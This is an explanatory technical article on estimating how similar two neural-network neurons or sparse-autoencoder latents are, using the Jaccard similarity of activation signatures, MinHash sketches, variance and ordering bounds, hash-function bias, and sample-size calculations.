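# Sketches of neuron activation patterns as estimates of similarity between neurons

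## What does it mean for two neurons to activate on the same inputs?

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers that reach its layer by its weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. On any input, a ReLU neuron is therefore either active, with a positive output, or inactive, with an output of exactly zero. In a language model, each input is one token (a word or part of a word) with the text before it, so a page of text provides several hundred inputs.

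Whether a neuron is active is informative on its own. In OPT, a family of language models with ReLU neurons, an active neuron adds its vector of outgoing weights, multiplied by its output, to the model's running representation of the token, while an inactive neuron adds nothing. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) recorded only whether each neuron was active. In the largest model they studied, with 66 billion parameters, they still found 5,351 neurons that are active on a few particular tokens and almost nothing else, such as one for "school", "School", "schooling" and their variants. Many newer models use smoother functions such as SiLU instead of ReLU (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026, *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*). SiLU almost never outputs exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold above which a neuron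 counts as active.

Single neurons can be awkward to study because one neuron may be active in several unrelated contexts. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give this as the reason for turning to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate model that researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying. Its encoder converts a vector of activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each number in the list. An entry in the list, together with its direction, is called a latent. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, keep the word "feature" for the property of the model that a latent may capture. This distinction is useful because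 latents and features need not correspond.

Latents are active far more rarely than most neurons. The autoencoders released in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) for Google's Gemma 3 models have between about 16,000 and a million latents, of which roughly 10 to 150 are active on a typical input. If an autoencoder has a million latents and 50 are active at a time, the average latent is active on one input in 20,000. Latents can otherwise be treated like neurons, so "neuron" below covers both unless the difference matters.

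Some people compare neurons to find duplicates. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), for example, counts about 1,700 latents in one autoencoder that overlap by more than half with their closest sibling in a hierarchy of concepts. Others want to group latents that tend to be active together, as in *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), or to find a neuron's counterpart in a second network. *Convergent Learning* (2015) matched neurons across image networks by correlating their activation values. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) did the same for language models, but only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one model met the criterion for a match.

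### Why weights are a poor basis for comparison

The obvious way to compare two neurons is to compare their weights. The trouble is that very different weights can give the same network.

Each hidden neuron in a ReLU network can be rescaled without changing what it passes to the next layer. For example, a neuron with incoming weights 1 and −2, bias 0.5 and a single outgoing weight of 3 has the sum 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 on the input (2, 0.5), and passes 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 to the next layer. If we multiply the incoming weights and the bias by ten and divide the outgoing weight by ten, the sum becomes 15, the outgoing weight becomes 0.3, and the next layer still receives 4.5. The same holds for every input and every positive factor, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ whenever $\alpha > 0$.

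The order of neurons within a layer is just as arbitrary. If two neurons swap places along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order. A layer of 2,048 neurons has 2,048! equivalent orderings, a number with nearly 5,900 digits. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that reordering preserves the network's output with any activation function, whereas free rescaling fails for functions such as the sigmoid or tanh, whose outputs do not scale in proportion to their inputs. Other changes to the weights also preserve the output. For example, *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) duplicates a neuron and halves the outgoing weights of both copies.

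*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) removes some of this freedom by fixing each neuron's scale. It divides the neuron's incoming weights and bias by the length of its weight vector, then adjusts the next layer's weights to compensate. Fixing the order of the neurons is harder. If they are sorted by bias, for example, one small training step can swap two neurons whose biases are nearly equal.

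The rescaled weights of two neurons in the same layer are comparable, but the angle between their weight vectors does not determine how often the neurons are active together. Suppose two neurons have identical weight vectors but different biases, so that one is active on half of all inputs and the other on one input in a thousand, always within that half. The angle between their weight vectors is zero, yet only 1 in 500 of the inputs that activate at least one of them activates both. Weights are even harder to compare across two networks, because a second-layer neuron's weights apply to the outputs of first-layer neurons, whose order and scale are arbitrary. Both networks can still receive the same original inputs, such as text or images, so their neurons can be compared by recording which are active on each input.

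### The activation region

The activation region of a neuron is the set of all possible inputs on which it is active. For a ReLU neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ this is

$$A = \{x : w \cdot x + b > 0\}.$$

The boundary, where the sum is zero, is a flat surface called a hyperplane, and the region is the half-space on one side of it. Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by the same positive number does not change the sign of the sum, so this rescaling, which makes raw weights unreliable, leaves the region unchanged.

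The half-space lies in the input space of the neuron's own layer. For a neuron in the first layer, this is the network's input space. For a neuron in a deeper layer, it is the space of the previous layer's outputs, and the corresponding set of network inputs is usually made up of several flat-sided pieces. For a latent, the shape of the active region depends on the activation function. A latent with the JumpReLU function, which sets everything below a learned positive threshold to zero, still has a half-space in the space of the activations the autoencoder decomposes. In a TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the *k* largest values on each input, whether one latent is active depends on all the others, so its region has a more complicated shape.

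To measure how far two regions overlap, Kutomanov confines them to a bounded box $K$ that covers the plausible inputs and divides the volume they share by the volume they cover between them:

$$J = \frac{\mathrm{vol}(A \cap B \cap K)}{\mathrm{vol}((A \cup B) \cap K)}.$$

The Jaccard similarity $J$ of two neurons' active regions is the size of their overlap divided by the size of their union. It runs from 0 for regions with no overlap to 1 for regions that coincide. If one neuron is active on the right half of a unit square and the other on the upper half, they share a quarter of the square and together cover three quarters, so $J = 1/3$.

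Nobody can carry out this calculation exactly for a layer with hundreds of inputs. Computing the volume of a polytope (a flat-sided shape) is #P-hard in general. A fast exact method would also count the solutions to a huge family of puzzles for which no fast counting method is known. *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes* (Gunluk, 2026) cites a proof by Dyer and Frieze that the problem is #P-hard even for a cube cut by a single half-space, which is the shape of one ReLU neuron's region inside a box.

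Gunluk gives an efficient algorithm for approximating the volume of some shapes of this kind, and randomised methods for approximating the volume of convex shapes in general go back to the 1980s. So the hardness result, which is Kutomanov's reason for abandoning volumes, does not quite rule them out. A better reason to abandon them is that volume is probably the wrong thing to measure. It counts every point of the box equally, and almost every point in a box of pixel values is static that no camera would produce. Two neurons could therefore overlap heavily on static and hardly at all on photographs. For most purposes, the overlap that matters is weighted by how often inputs occur. This is the probability that both neurons are active, divided by the probability that at least one is.

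### From bits to J

Those probabilities are not available either, but we can estimate them by counting. We run the network on a finite list of $N$ inputs, called the sample, and for each input record 1 if the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. The resulting string of $N$ bits is the neuron's signature. Kutomanov recommends drawing the sample from real data to study how a network behaves in use, and spreading it systematically over the input space to study the neuron in general.

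Here are the signatures of two invented neurons on twelve inputs:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron A is active on five inputs and neuron B on four, which gives them activation rates of 5/12 and 4/12. Both are active on inputs 2, 6 and 8. At least one is active on inputs 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 11. The second count, six, is the union count $M$. The Jaccard similarity of the two signatures is the first count divided by the second:

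$$J = \frac{3}{6} = 0.5.$$

The totals 5, 4 and 3 would have been enough, since the union count is always the sum of the two separate counts minus the shared count: 5 + 4 − 3 = 6.

$J$ is designed to ignore the six inputs on which neither neuron is active. Some other measures include them, such as the simple matching coefficient, one of several alternatives in *The Geometry of Concepts*. It counts shared inactivity as agreement and gives this pair (3 + 6)/12 = 0.75. With a thousand more inputs on which both neurons are inactive, simple matching rises to 0.997 while $J$ stays at 0.5. For latents that are active on one input in thousands, a measure that counts shared inactivity would make nearly every pair look almost identical.

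The drawback is that $J$ depends on only $M$ inputs, however large $N$ is, so a single bit can change it noticeably. If neuron A had been inactive on input 8, the shared count would fall to two, the union count would still be six because neuron B is active there, and $J$ would drop from 0.5 to 0.33.

### Neurons that are never or always active

A neuron that is active on no input in the sample has a signature of all zeros. Such neurons are common. Voita and colleagues found that in some layers of OPT's 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons were not active on any of over 20 million tokens. Researchers call these neurons dead, though a sample can't distinguish a neuron that can never activate from one that activates only on patterns too rare to appear in the sample. The two are easier to confuse when the sample is short. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse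 Autoencoders* (2026) reports that counts from a single batch often mark latents that rarely activate as dead, and uses windows of ten to fifty million tokens instead.

For two dead neurons, $J$ is zero divided by zero. Kutomanov sets it to 1 because the signatures are identical, but then excludes dead neurons from the comparison. The exclusion is worth keeping because a layer with 1,000 dead neurons would otherwise contain 499,500 pairs with $J = 1$, without evidence that any two of these neurons have anything in common.

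A neuron at the other extreme is active on every input in the sample. Its overlap with any other neuron B is the number of inputs that activate B, and its union with B is the entire sample, so $J$ equals B's activation rate, regardless of which inputs activate B. Kutomanov drops these neurons as well. They may still be of interest, since the size of their output can vary while the bit stays at 1. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) finds that latents with very high activation rates track properties such as a token's position in the sentence or its part of speech.

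Two ordinary neurons can also have identical signatures. Kutomanov keeps one of them to represent the group, which is reasonable for bookkeeping, but a $J$ of 1 on the sample does not prove that their activation regions coincide. The boundaries of these regions may differ in a part of input space that contains no sample inputs.

### Three different values of J

That last case shows why "the similarity of two neurons" is ambiguous. Three quantities go by that name.

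The first is $J$ over the whole input distribution, which is the ratio of probabilities with every possible input weighted by how often it occurs. Researchers usually want to know this value, but nobody observes it directly. It also depends on the distribution, so two latents might overlap heavily on computer code and barely on legal documents.

The second is $J$ on the sample, which is 0.5 in the worked example. It can be computed exactly from the signatures, but it is only an estimate of $J$ on the distribution. Biologists are in the same situation when they compute the Jaccard similarity of two species from records of the sites where each occurs. *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods* (2019) notes that they have seldom tested whether the resulting similarity could be due to chance, and provides a test.

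The third is a sketch's estimate of $J$ on the sample. Kutomanov settles on a sample of two million inputs, so each signature takes up 250 kilobytes. A layer of 2,048 neurons has about 2.1 million pairs to compare. A sketch replaces each signature with a short random summary. MinHash, the sketch Kutomanov uses, stores $K$ values called slots and estimates $J$ as the share of slots on which two sketches agree.

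Suppose that the similarity between neurons A and B is 0.42 over the whole distribution. The sample of twelve inputs gives 0.5, and a MinHash sketch with ten slots, six of which agree, gives 0.6. More slots would bring the sketch's estimate closer to 0.5, but only more inputs can be expected to close the gap between 0.5 and 0.42.

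## How does a short sketch estimate the overlap of two activation sets?

We have to make a neuron's sketch before we know which other neurons we will compare it with, so MinHash makes its random choices once and uses the same ones for every neuron. If we instead drew a random tenth of each neuron's active inputs separately, the lists for two identical neurons would barely overlap, and we would estimate $J$ to be about 0.05 instead of 1.

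### Building the sketch

In the twelve-input example, neuron A is active on inputs 2, 3, 6, 8 and 11, and neuron B on inputs 2, 5, 6 and 8. To fill the first slot, we put the twelve inputs in a random order, say 9, 3, 12, 6, 1, 8, 5, 2, 10, 7, 11, 4. We then go down the list until we reach an input that activates A. The first is input 3, so A's first slot holds 3. The first input on the same list that activates B is 6, so B's first slot holds 6 and differs from A's.

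For the second slot we shuffle the inputs again and repeat the procedure. Here are ten slots, with each ordering cut off once both neurons have an entry:

| Slot | Ordering begins | A stores | B stores | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 3, 12, 6 | 3 | 6 | no |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | yes |
| 3 | 4, 10, 6 | 6 | 6 | yes |
| 4 | 5, 7, 2 | 2 | 5 | no |
| 5 | 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 6 | 12, 7, 8 | 8 | 8 | yes |
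| 7 | 11, 4, 8 | 11 | 8 | no |
| 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | yes |
| 9 | 10, 3, 5 | 3 | 5 | no |
| 10 | 7, 9, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | yes |

A's sketch is the column (3, 8, 6, 2, 2, 8, 11, 6, 3, 2), and B's is the column next to it. Six of the ten slots match, so the estimate of $J$ is 0.6, whereas the full signatures give 0.5. Only matches within the same slot count. A's 2 in slot 4 and B's 2 in slot 5 come from different orderings, so their match is not evidence of overlap.

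Kutomanov stores the input's position in the ordering instead of its number, so A's first slot would hold 2 (input 3 comes second) and B's would hold 4. The comparison gives the same result because both neurons use the same ordering. A dead neuron has no first active input, so there is nothing to store, which is another reason to leave dead neurons out.

A sketch of ten slots is no smaller than a signature of twelve bits, but a sketch of 512 four-byte slots takes up two kilobytes, compared with 250 kilobytes for a signature of two million bits. Slots can be even smaller if we accept that some will agree by accident, and *Differentially Private Sketches for Jaccard Similarity Estimation* (2020) gives a correction for these accidental agreements.

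### Why a slot agrees with probability J

Six of the twelve inputs activate neither neuron. Their positions in the ordering don't affect what either neuron stores, so we can ignore them. This leaves the $M = 6$ inputs that activate at least one neuron. Because the ordering is random, each is equally likely to come first of the six.

Suppose the first of them activates both neurons, as inputs 2, 6 and 8 do. Then both neurons store it and the slots agree. Now suppose it activates only one, as input 3 activates only A. A stores it, B has to store something further down, and the slots differ. The slots therefore agree exactly when the first of the $M$ inputs is a shared one, and the probability of that is

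$$\frac{\text{inputs that activate both}}{M} = J.$$

For A and B it is 3/6. Each slot is in effect one random draw from the inputs that activate at least one of the two neurons, with a record of whether that input activates both. We can make this draw without comparing the two signatures directly.

The argument goes back to Broder's 1997 paper *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, which dealt with finding near-duplicate web pages. Broder treated each page as a set of short word sequences and used sketches to cluster more than 30 million pages from the AltaVista search engine. About 12.3 million of them closely resembled at least one other page.

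Broder's own sketch differs slightly from the one above: it uses a single ordering and keeps the first $s$ active inputs. With the ordering 9, 3, 12, 6, 1, 8, 5, 2, 10, 7, 11, 4 and $s = 3$, A keeps 3, 6 and 8, and B keeps 6, 8 and 5. To compare them, we merge the two lists and take the three earliest inputs, which are 3, 6 and 8. Both neurons kept two of these, so the estimate is 2/3. *Min-Wise Independent Permutations*, by Broder, Charikar and colleagues, describes the version with a fresh ordering for every slot and suggests a hundred orderings. Kutomanov uses this version for neurons.

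### The mean and the spread

Let $X_t$ be 1 if slot $t$ agrees and 0 if it does not. The estimate is the average over the $K$ slots:

$$\hat{J} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} X_t.$$

Each $X_t$ is 1 with probability $J$, so its mean is $J$, and so is the mean of $\hat{J}$. The estimator is therefore unbiased, meaning that estimates from many sketches, each made with fresh orderings, would average out to the $J$ of the full signatures.

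The spread takes one more step. Since $X_t$ is only ever 0 or 1, its square equals itself, and its variance is $J - J^2 = J(1-J)$. The orderings are independent, so the variances add up to $KJ(1-J)$ for the sum. Dividing the sum by $K$ divides its variance by $K^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{J}) = \frac{J(1-J)}{K}.$$

For A and B with ten slots, the variance is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.16, so an estimate of 0.6 is common when the true value is 0.5. With 512 slots, the standard deviation falls to 0.022. Halving that takes four times as many slots.

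The formula does not include the number of inputs, so a 512-slot sketch is equally accurate for signatures of ten thousand bits and ten million bits if $J$ is the same.

The standard deviation of the estimate is largest at $J = 0.5$ and shrinks as $J$ approaches 0 or 1. This makes the method look more accurate than it is at low $J$, where most pairs of latents probably lie. With 512 slots and $J = 0.02$, the standard deviation is only 0.006, but that is nearly a third of $J$.

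Broder thought 100 samples were reasonable and 200 were more than enough, but he mainly needed to avoid mistaking pages that were less than 50% alike for pages that were more than 90% alike. Finding the closest match for a neuron may require a finer distinction, such as between candidates with similarities of 0.60 and 0.65.

### Putting two pairs in the right order

For matching neurons, the order of the similarities often matters more than their exact values. Kutomanov estimates the Jaccard distance, $1 - J$, by the share of slots that differ, which we can call the sketch distance. Suppose the true distances of two pairs of neurons differ by $d$. How likely is the sketch to put the two pairs in the right order?

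Kutomanov answers with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean. If $K$ independent values all lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average exceeds its mean by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2K\varepsilon^2}$, and the same holds for falling short. Now take the midpoint between the two true distances. The sketch can only get the order wrong if at least one of the two estimates reaches the midpoint, which means an error of at least $d/2$. Each estimate does so with probability at most $e^{-Kd^2/2}$. Adding the two probabilities gives

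$$P(\text{right order}) \ge 1 - 2e^{-Kd^2/2}.$$

To make the right-hand side 95%, we need $K \ge 2\ln(40)/d^2$. This comes to 738 slots for $d = 0.1$ and about 2,950 for $d = 0.05$.

We can do better by treating the two pairs together. In each slot, score +1 if only the more distant pair differs, −1 if only the closer pair differs, and 0 otherwise. Call the score $D_t$. Its mean is exactly $d$, and the sketch gets the order right whenever the average score is positive. So a wrong order (or a tie) requires the average to fall short of its mean by at least $d$. The scores of different slots are independent even if the two pairs have a neuron in common, because each slot has its own ordering. They lie in an interval of width 2, and for such values Hoeffding's inequality gives

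$$P(\bar{D} \le 0) \le \exp\left(-\frac{2Kd^2}{2^2}\right) = e^{-Kd^2/2}.$$

The factor of 2 disappears because there is now only one bad event, not two. The requirement becomes $K \ge 2\ln(20)/d^2$, or about 600 slots for $d = 0.1$.

Even 600 slots are more than necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality ignores the actual variance of the scores. In the hardest case, neuron A is active on 100 inputs, B is active on 55 of them, and C on the other 45, so $J$ is 0.55 for A and B and 0.45 for A and C. Every slot of A's sketch agrees with exactly one of the other two, so the sketch has to detect a 55–45 majority, and fewer than 300 slots are enough to do this with 95% probability. If the two pairs instead have no active inputs in common, about 145 slots are enough, according to a normal approximation.

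However, these figures all apply to a single comparison chosen in advance. Among the 2.1 million pairs in a layer of 2,048 neurons, some estimates will be far off. If every estimate is within 0.05 of the truth, any two distances at least 0.1 apart will be in the right order. By the same inequality, about 3,650 slots are enough to be 95% sure of this. That is five times Kutomanov's figure, a small increase for a guarantee that covers trillions of comparisons.

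### The triangle inequality always holds

For any set of orderings, the sketch distance obeys the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Kutomanov cautions that statistical fluctuations may break the rule for a particular set of orderings and that only the expected distance is sure to obey it, but a short proof shows that this is mistaken.

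Look at any slot where A and C store different inputs. B stores a single input there, which cannot equal both of theirs, so B differs from A or from C (or from both). Every slot that adds one to the count of differences between A and C therefore adds at least one to the other two counts combined. Summing over the slots and dividing by $K$ gives

$$\rho(A,C) \le \rho(A,B) + \rho(B,C),$$

where $\rho$ is the sketch distance. Chance plays no part in this. The inequality holds for every set of orderings, for one slot or a thousand, and even if the orderings are badly shuffled. If A and B differ in four slots out of ten and B and C differ in one, A and C differ in at most five.

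Many clustering and search methods use the triangle inequality to skip comparisons, and they can safely do so on sketches because the sketch distance obeys it. This also gives an easy proof that the exact Jaccard distance, $1 - J$, obeys the inequality, which Broder states but does not prove because he considers the proof tedious. The sketch distance obeys the inequality under every ordering, so its average over all orderings, which is $1 - J$, does too.

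Sketch distance lacks one property of a true distance, because two neurons with different signatures can have identical sketches and so a distance of zero. Kutomanov gives the probability of this as $J^K$, which is 0.000027 for $J = 0.9$ and 100 slots. The probability can be high for near-duplicates. If at least one of two neurons is active on each of 10,000 inputs, and they disagree on only one of those inputs, $J$ is 0.9999 and all slots of a 512-slot sketch match about 95% of the time. Finding exact duplicates therefore requires checking the candidates against their full signatures.

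### How many values J can take

Kutomanov also states that for signatures of length $N$, $J$ can take no more than $N + 1$ distinct values, so that two different values are at least about $1/N$ apart. This is wrong as soon as $N$ reaches 3. With four inputs the possible values are

$$0,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac13,\ \tfrac12,\ \tfrac23,\ \tfrac34,\ 1,$$

which makes seven, not five. The figure $N + 1$ would be right if every pair of neurons had a union count of $N$, but the union count varies from pair to pair, and the denominator of $J$ varies with it.

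With $N \ge 2$ inputs, $J$ can equal any fraction $a/M$ with $0 \le a \le M$ and $1 \le M \le N$. It equals $a/M$ when both neurons are active on $a$ inputs, only one of them is active on another $M - a$, and neither is active on the rest. These fractions form a Farey sequence, whose length grows as roughly $0.3N^2$. $J$ can take 47 values with twelve inputs and more than a trillion with two million.

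The smallest gap is correspondingly finer. Two different fractions with denominators $m$ and $n$ differ by a whole number divided by $mn$, so by at least $1/(mn)$. If the denominators are different, $mn$ is at most $N(N-1)$, and the fractions $1/(N-1)$ and $1/N$ are exactly that close. If the denominators are equal, the gap is at least $1/N$, which is larger. For $N \ge 2$ the smallest gap is therefore

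$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)}.$$

The ordering theorem is about the difference between two distances, which can be far smaller than $1/N$. The confusion arises because the smallest nonzero *distance* between two neurons is $1/N$, as Kutomanov notes elsewhere.

The error matters little. Kutomanov attaches the condition $d \ge 1/N$ to the theorem, but the proof never uses it, so we can drop it. The bound is also useless for differences that small. For $d = 1/N$ and two million inputs, it would require over 20 trillion slots to guarantee the right order. In any sketch of a reasonable size, the number of slots limits which differences we can detect far more than the spacing of the values does.

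### Hash functions in place of random orderings

Everything so far assumes perfectly random orderings. Most software instead uses hash functions, which only approximate them. A hash function is a fixed formula that turns each input's number into another number that looks random, and the input with the smallest result counts as first. In the idealised version that Musco (2026) teaches in the data science course *COMPSCI 514*, every input gets an independent random number between 0 and 1, so ties never happen and sorting by these numbers gives a perfectly random ordering.

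The proof above relies on a family of orderings in which every member of every set is equally likely to come first. Broder and colleagues call such a family min-wise independent and show that it must be very large, which is the reason for accepting an approximation. In a set of $j$ inputs, each must come first equally often, so the number of orderings must be divisible by $j$. This holds for every $j$ up to $N$, so the family must be at least as large as the smallest number divisible by all of 1, 2, ..., $N$. That number is 27,720 for twelve inputs and grows roughly as $e^N$.

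Among the cheapest formulas is $ax + b \bmod p$, where $x$ is the input's number, $p$ is a prime, and $a$ and $b$ are random. Broder and colleagues prove that it is unfair to runs of consecutive numbers. For the set $0, 1, \dots, k$, the input at the end of the run comes first with a probability of about

$$\frac{3 \ln k}{\pi^2 k},$$

when a fair share would be close to $1/k$. With a run of a thousand inputs this is about twice the fair share, and the excess keeps growing with the length of the run. They still expected such formulas to be good enough for many practical purposes.

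In *Practical Hash Functions for Similarity Estimation and Dimensionality Reduction*, Dahlgaard, Knudsen and Thorup (2017) tested several hash functions in a faster variant of MinHash. They found that $ax + b \bmod p$ can give biased and widely scattered estimates on both real and synthetic data. Two more elaborate functions, MurmurHash3 and mixed tabulation, behaved like truly random ones, but only mixed tabulation has been proved to do so on any data. Mixed tabulation took 43 milliseconds to hash ten million numbers, compared with 18 for the simple formula and 60 for MurmurHash3, so using the simple formula saves little time.

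Neuron signatures seem to be the kind of data that biases the estimate. If we number the tokens of a text in order, a latent that is active throughout a passage of computer code has a long run of consecutive active inputs. Adding more slots will not help, because averaging does not remove a bias that all the slots share. The variance formula would give a small error even though the estimate is centered on the wrong value.

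Some hash functions are less biased on larger sets. *Simple tabulation* splits the input's number into $c$ pieces, looks each piece up in a table of random bits and combines the results. *Approximately Minwise Independence with Twisted Tabulation* (2014) cites a proof that its bias shrinks roughly as $1/n^{1/c}$ for a set of $n$ inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. With four pieces, a set must be about 10,000 times as large for the bias to fall by a factor of ten.

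For neurons, we can avoid the problem of biased hash functions by shuffling the list of inputs with a good random number generator. Broder and colleagues could not do this because they had to order $2^{64}$ possible word sequences, too many to store in a shuffled list. A shuffled list of two million inputs takes up eight megabytes. We can use it to fill one slot in the sketch of every neuron in the layer, then discard it before making the next. Hash functions remain convenient when the sample keeps growing, because they assign a place to each new input without a reshuffle.

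### Tighter guarantees

Hoeffding's inequality treats all values of $J$ alike, and for small $J$ it is much too pessimistic. The Chernoff bound takes $J$ into account. For MinHash with independent random orderings, it gives

$$P\big(\hat{J} \ge (1+\delta)J\big) \le \left(\frac{e^{\delta}}{(1+\delta)^{1+\delta}}\right)^{KJ}$$

for any $\delta > 0$. Take two latents with $J = 0.02$ and 512 slots, and ask how likely the estimate is to reach 0.06. Hoeffding's inequality only guarantees that the probability is below 19%. The Chernoff bound puts it below two in a million. Pairs with little overlap are therefore very unlikely to pass for close matches, which is reassuring if a layer contains millions of such pairs.

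Several later sketches are designed to keep this guarantee but be faster to build. In *Fast Similarity Sketching*, Dahlgaard, Knudsen and Thorup (2017) assign the active inputs at random to $K$ bins and keep the smallest hash value in each bin. If any bins are empty, they repeat the assignment with a new hash function each time until every bin has an entry. The estimate is unbiased, and they prove a Chernoff bound for it. The printed bound has the exponent $K$ instead of $KJ$. With ten slots, $J = 0.1$ and $\delta = 1$, it implies that the probability of two or more agreements is below about 2%, but for large sets the probability is about 26%.

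The new sketch can also be more accurate than MinHash because it repeats inputs less often. MinHash samples with replacement, so it can draw the same input more than once, and it does so more often when the union count is smaller. In the ten-slot table, slots 5 and 10 both landed on input 2, so slot 10 added no information. *Fast Similarity Sketching* puts an input into only one bin per round, which avoids some of the repetition. *SuperMinHash* (2017) uses a different method to reduce repetition and has a strictly smaller variance than MinHash for the same number of slots.

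Broder's original sketch, with its single ordering, never draws an input twice. This lets us work out how much there is to gain. If it keeps $s$ inputs and the union count $M$ is at least $s$, the variance is

$$\frac{J(1-J)}{s}\cdot\frac{M-s}{M-1}.$$

The second factor is the ratio of the estimate's variance to that of MinHash with $s$ slots. With $s = 512$, it is 0.995 for two neurons with a union count $M$ of 100,000, so the choice of sketch barely affects accuracy. For two rarely active latents with a union count of 600, it is 0.15, so the standard deviation is less than half that of MinHash. At $M = 512$ the factor is zero and the estimate is exact, but the sketches then contain every active input of both latents and are no longer summaries.

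## How many sample inputs does a reliable comparison need?

Kutomanov's sample of two million inputs comes from a calculation for a layer of 2,048 neurons with 512 inputs each. The calculation gives 2,054,825 sample inputs, enough to estimate every neuron's activation rate to within 0.05 with 99% confidence. If we fix the neurons before drawing the sample, this is about 800 times as many as we need for those estimates. Estimating $J$ between two rarely active latents, however, can require more than 20 times as many sample inputs as this calculation gives.

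### The Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound

The calculation uses Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) theory, which gives conditions for sample frequencies to be close to the true probabilities for every set in a class at once. Here the sets are half-spaces, the activation regions of ReLU neurons. There are infinitely many half-spaces, so we can't add up their error probabilities. Instead, we count signatures. Half-spaces that contain the same sample points share a signature, and $N$ points have far fewer possible signatures than the $2^N$ bit strings of length $N$.

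How many there are depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the sets can divide in every possible way. In the plane, half-spaces can pick out all eight subsets of three points that do not lie on a line, but no four points allow all sixteen, so the VC dimension is 3. In 512 dimensions it is 513. If $v$ is the VC dimension, $N$ points have at most $(eN/v)^v$ signatures. The proof compares the sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size, which replaces $N$ with $2N$ in this count. Kutomanov's condition is

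$$N \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left[v\ln\frac{2eN}{v} + \ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of neurons, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ is the permitted error and $\delta = 0.01$ is the permitted probability of exceeding it. Since $N$ is on both sides, we have to solve for it by iteration. At the solution, the first term in the brackets is 5,124 and the second is 13. The first is the logarithm of the number of signatures, which is about $10^{2225}$.

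The factor $n$ in the second term is redundant, because a bound that holds for every half-space already holds for these 2,048, but it adds only about 3,400 inputs. The constants matter more. The theorem's original 1971 version has $8/\varepsilon^2$ in place of $1/\varepsilon^2$ and would require about 20 million inputs.

### Neurons fixed in advance

Now suppose that the network is already trained and we draw new inputs. We only need accurate rates for 2,048 particular regions. Each neuron's activation rate on the sample is an average of $N$ independent zeros and ones, so by Hoeffding's inequality it misses the true rate by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. The probability that any of the 2,048 rates misses is at most 2,048 times as large. Setting this to 1% gives

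$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2 \cdot 2048/0.01)}{2 \cdot 0.05^2} = \frac{12.92}{0.005} \approx 2{,}585.$$

The number of sample inputs needed does not depend on the input dimension or the shape of the regions. The same 2,585 samples are enough for neurons with 50,000 inputs each, neurons in deep layers, and latents in a TopK autoencoder. A million latents would need only 3,823 samples.

The two answers differ so much because Kutomanov assigns a VC dimension of 513 to each neuron. VC dimension is a property of a class of regions, and a class with a single fixed region has dimension zero because that region can't both include and exclude the same point.

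### When the larger bound is the right one

The shorter calculation fails if the neurons depend on the sample. Training moves a neuron's boundary in response to the training inputs, so its activation rate on those inputs may differ from its rate on new ones. The VC bound still holds because it covers every half-space that training could have produced.

Kutomanov's own experiment is an example. It compares two networks with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons each, for which the VC formula gives 15,823 inputs. Kutomanov generated 16,000 points, trained both networks on 80% of them, and then computed the signatures on all 16,000. The larger bound is therefore the relevant one. But the 3,200 points left out of training would have been enough on their own, since the formula for fixed neurons gives 1,892 for the 64 neurons in the two networks. (Both formulas assume independent points, which Kutomanov's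 were not, as explained below.)

For a neuron in a deeper layer, the VC dimension of half-spaces is not enough if the earlier layers were trained on the sample. We would then need the VC dimension of all the functions the network could compute up to that neuron, which can exceed the number of weights. A single layer of 2,048 neurons with 512 inputs each has over a million weights. It is much easier to avoid this problem by running the network on text it was not trained on.

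Choosing neurons after seeing the sample causes a milder problem. If we pick the most active neuron in a fixed layer, the 2,585 inputs are still enough, because the guarantee holds for all 2,048 neurons at once. But a guarantee for one pair of neurons doesn't cover a pair chosen from the same sample. The pair with the highest $J$ out of 2.1 million probably ranks first partly by luck, and its $J$ will tend to be lower on new inputs. Suvorikova and colleagues avoid this by selecting latents on one set of documents and measuring them on another.

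### The sampling error of J

Neither bound covers $J$. If a latent is active on one token in 20,000, an estimated activation rate of zero is well within 0.05 of the true rate. Even knowing the rates exactly would not help much, since two neurons each active on 30% of inputs can have any $J$ from 0 to 1.

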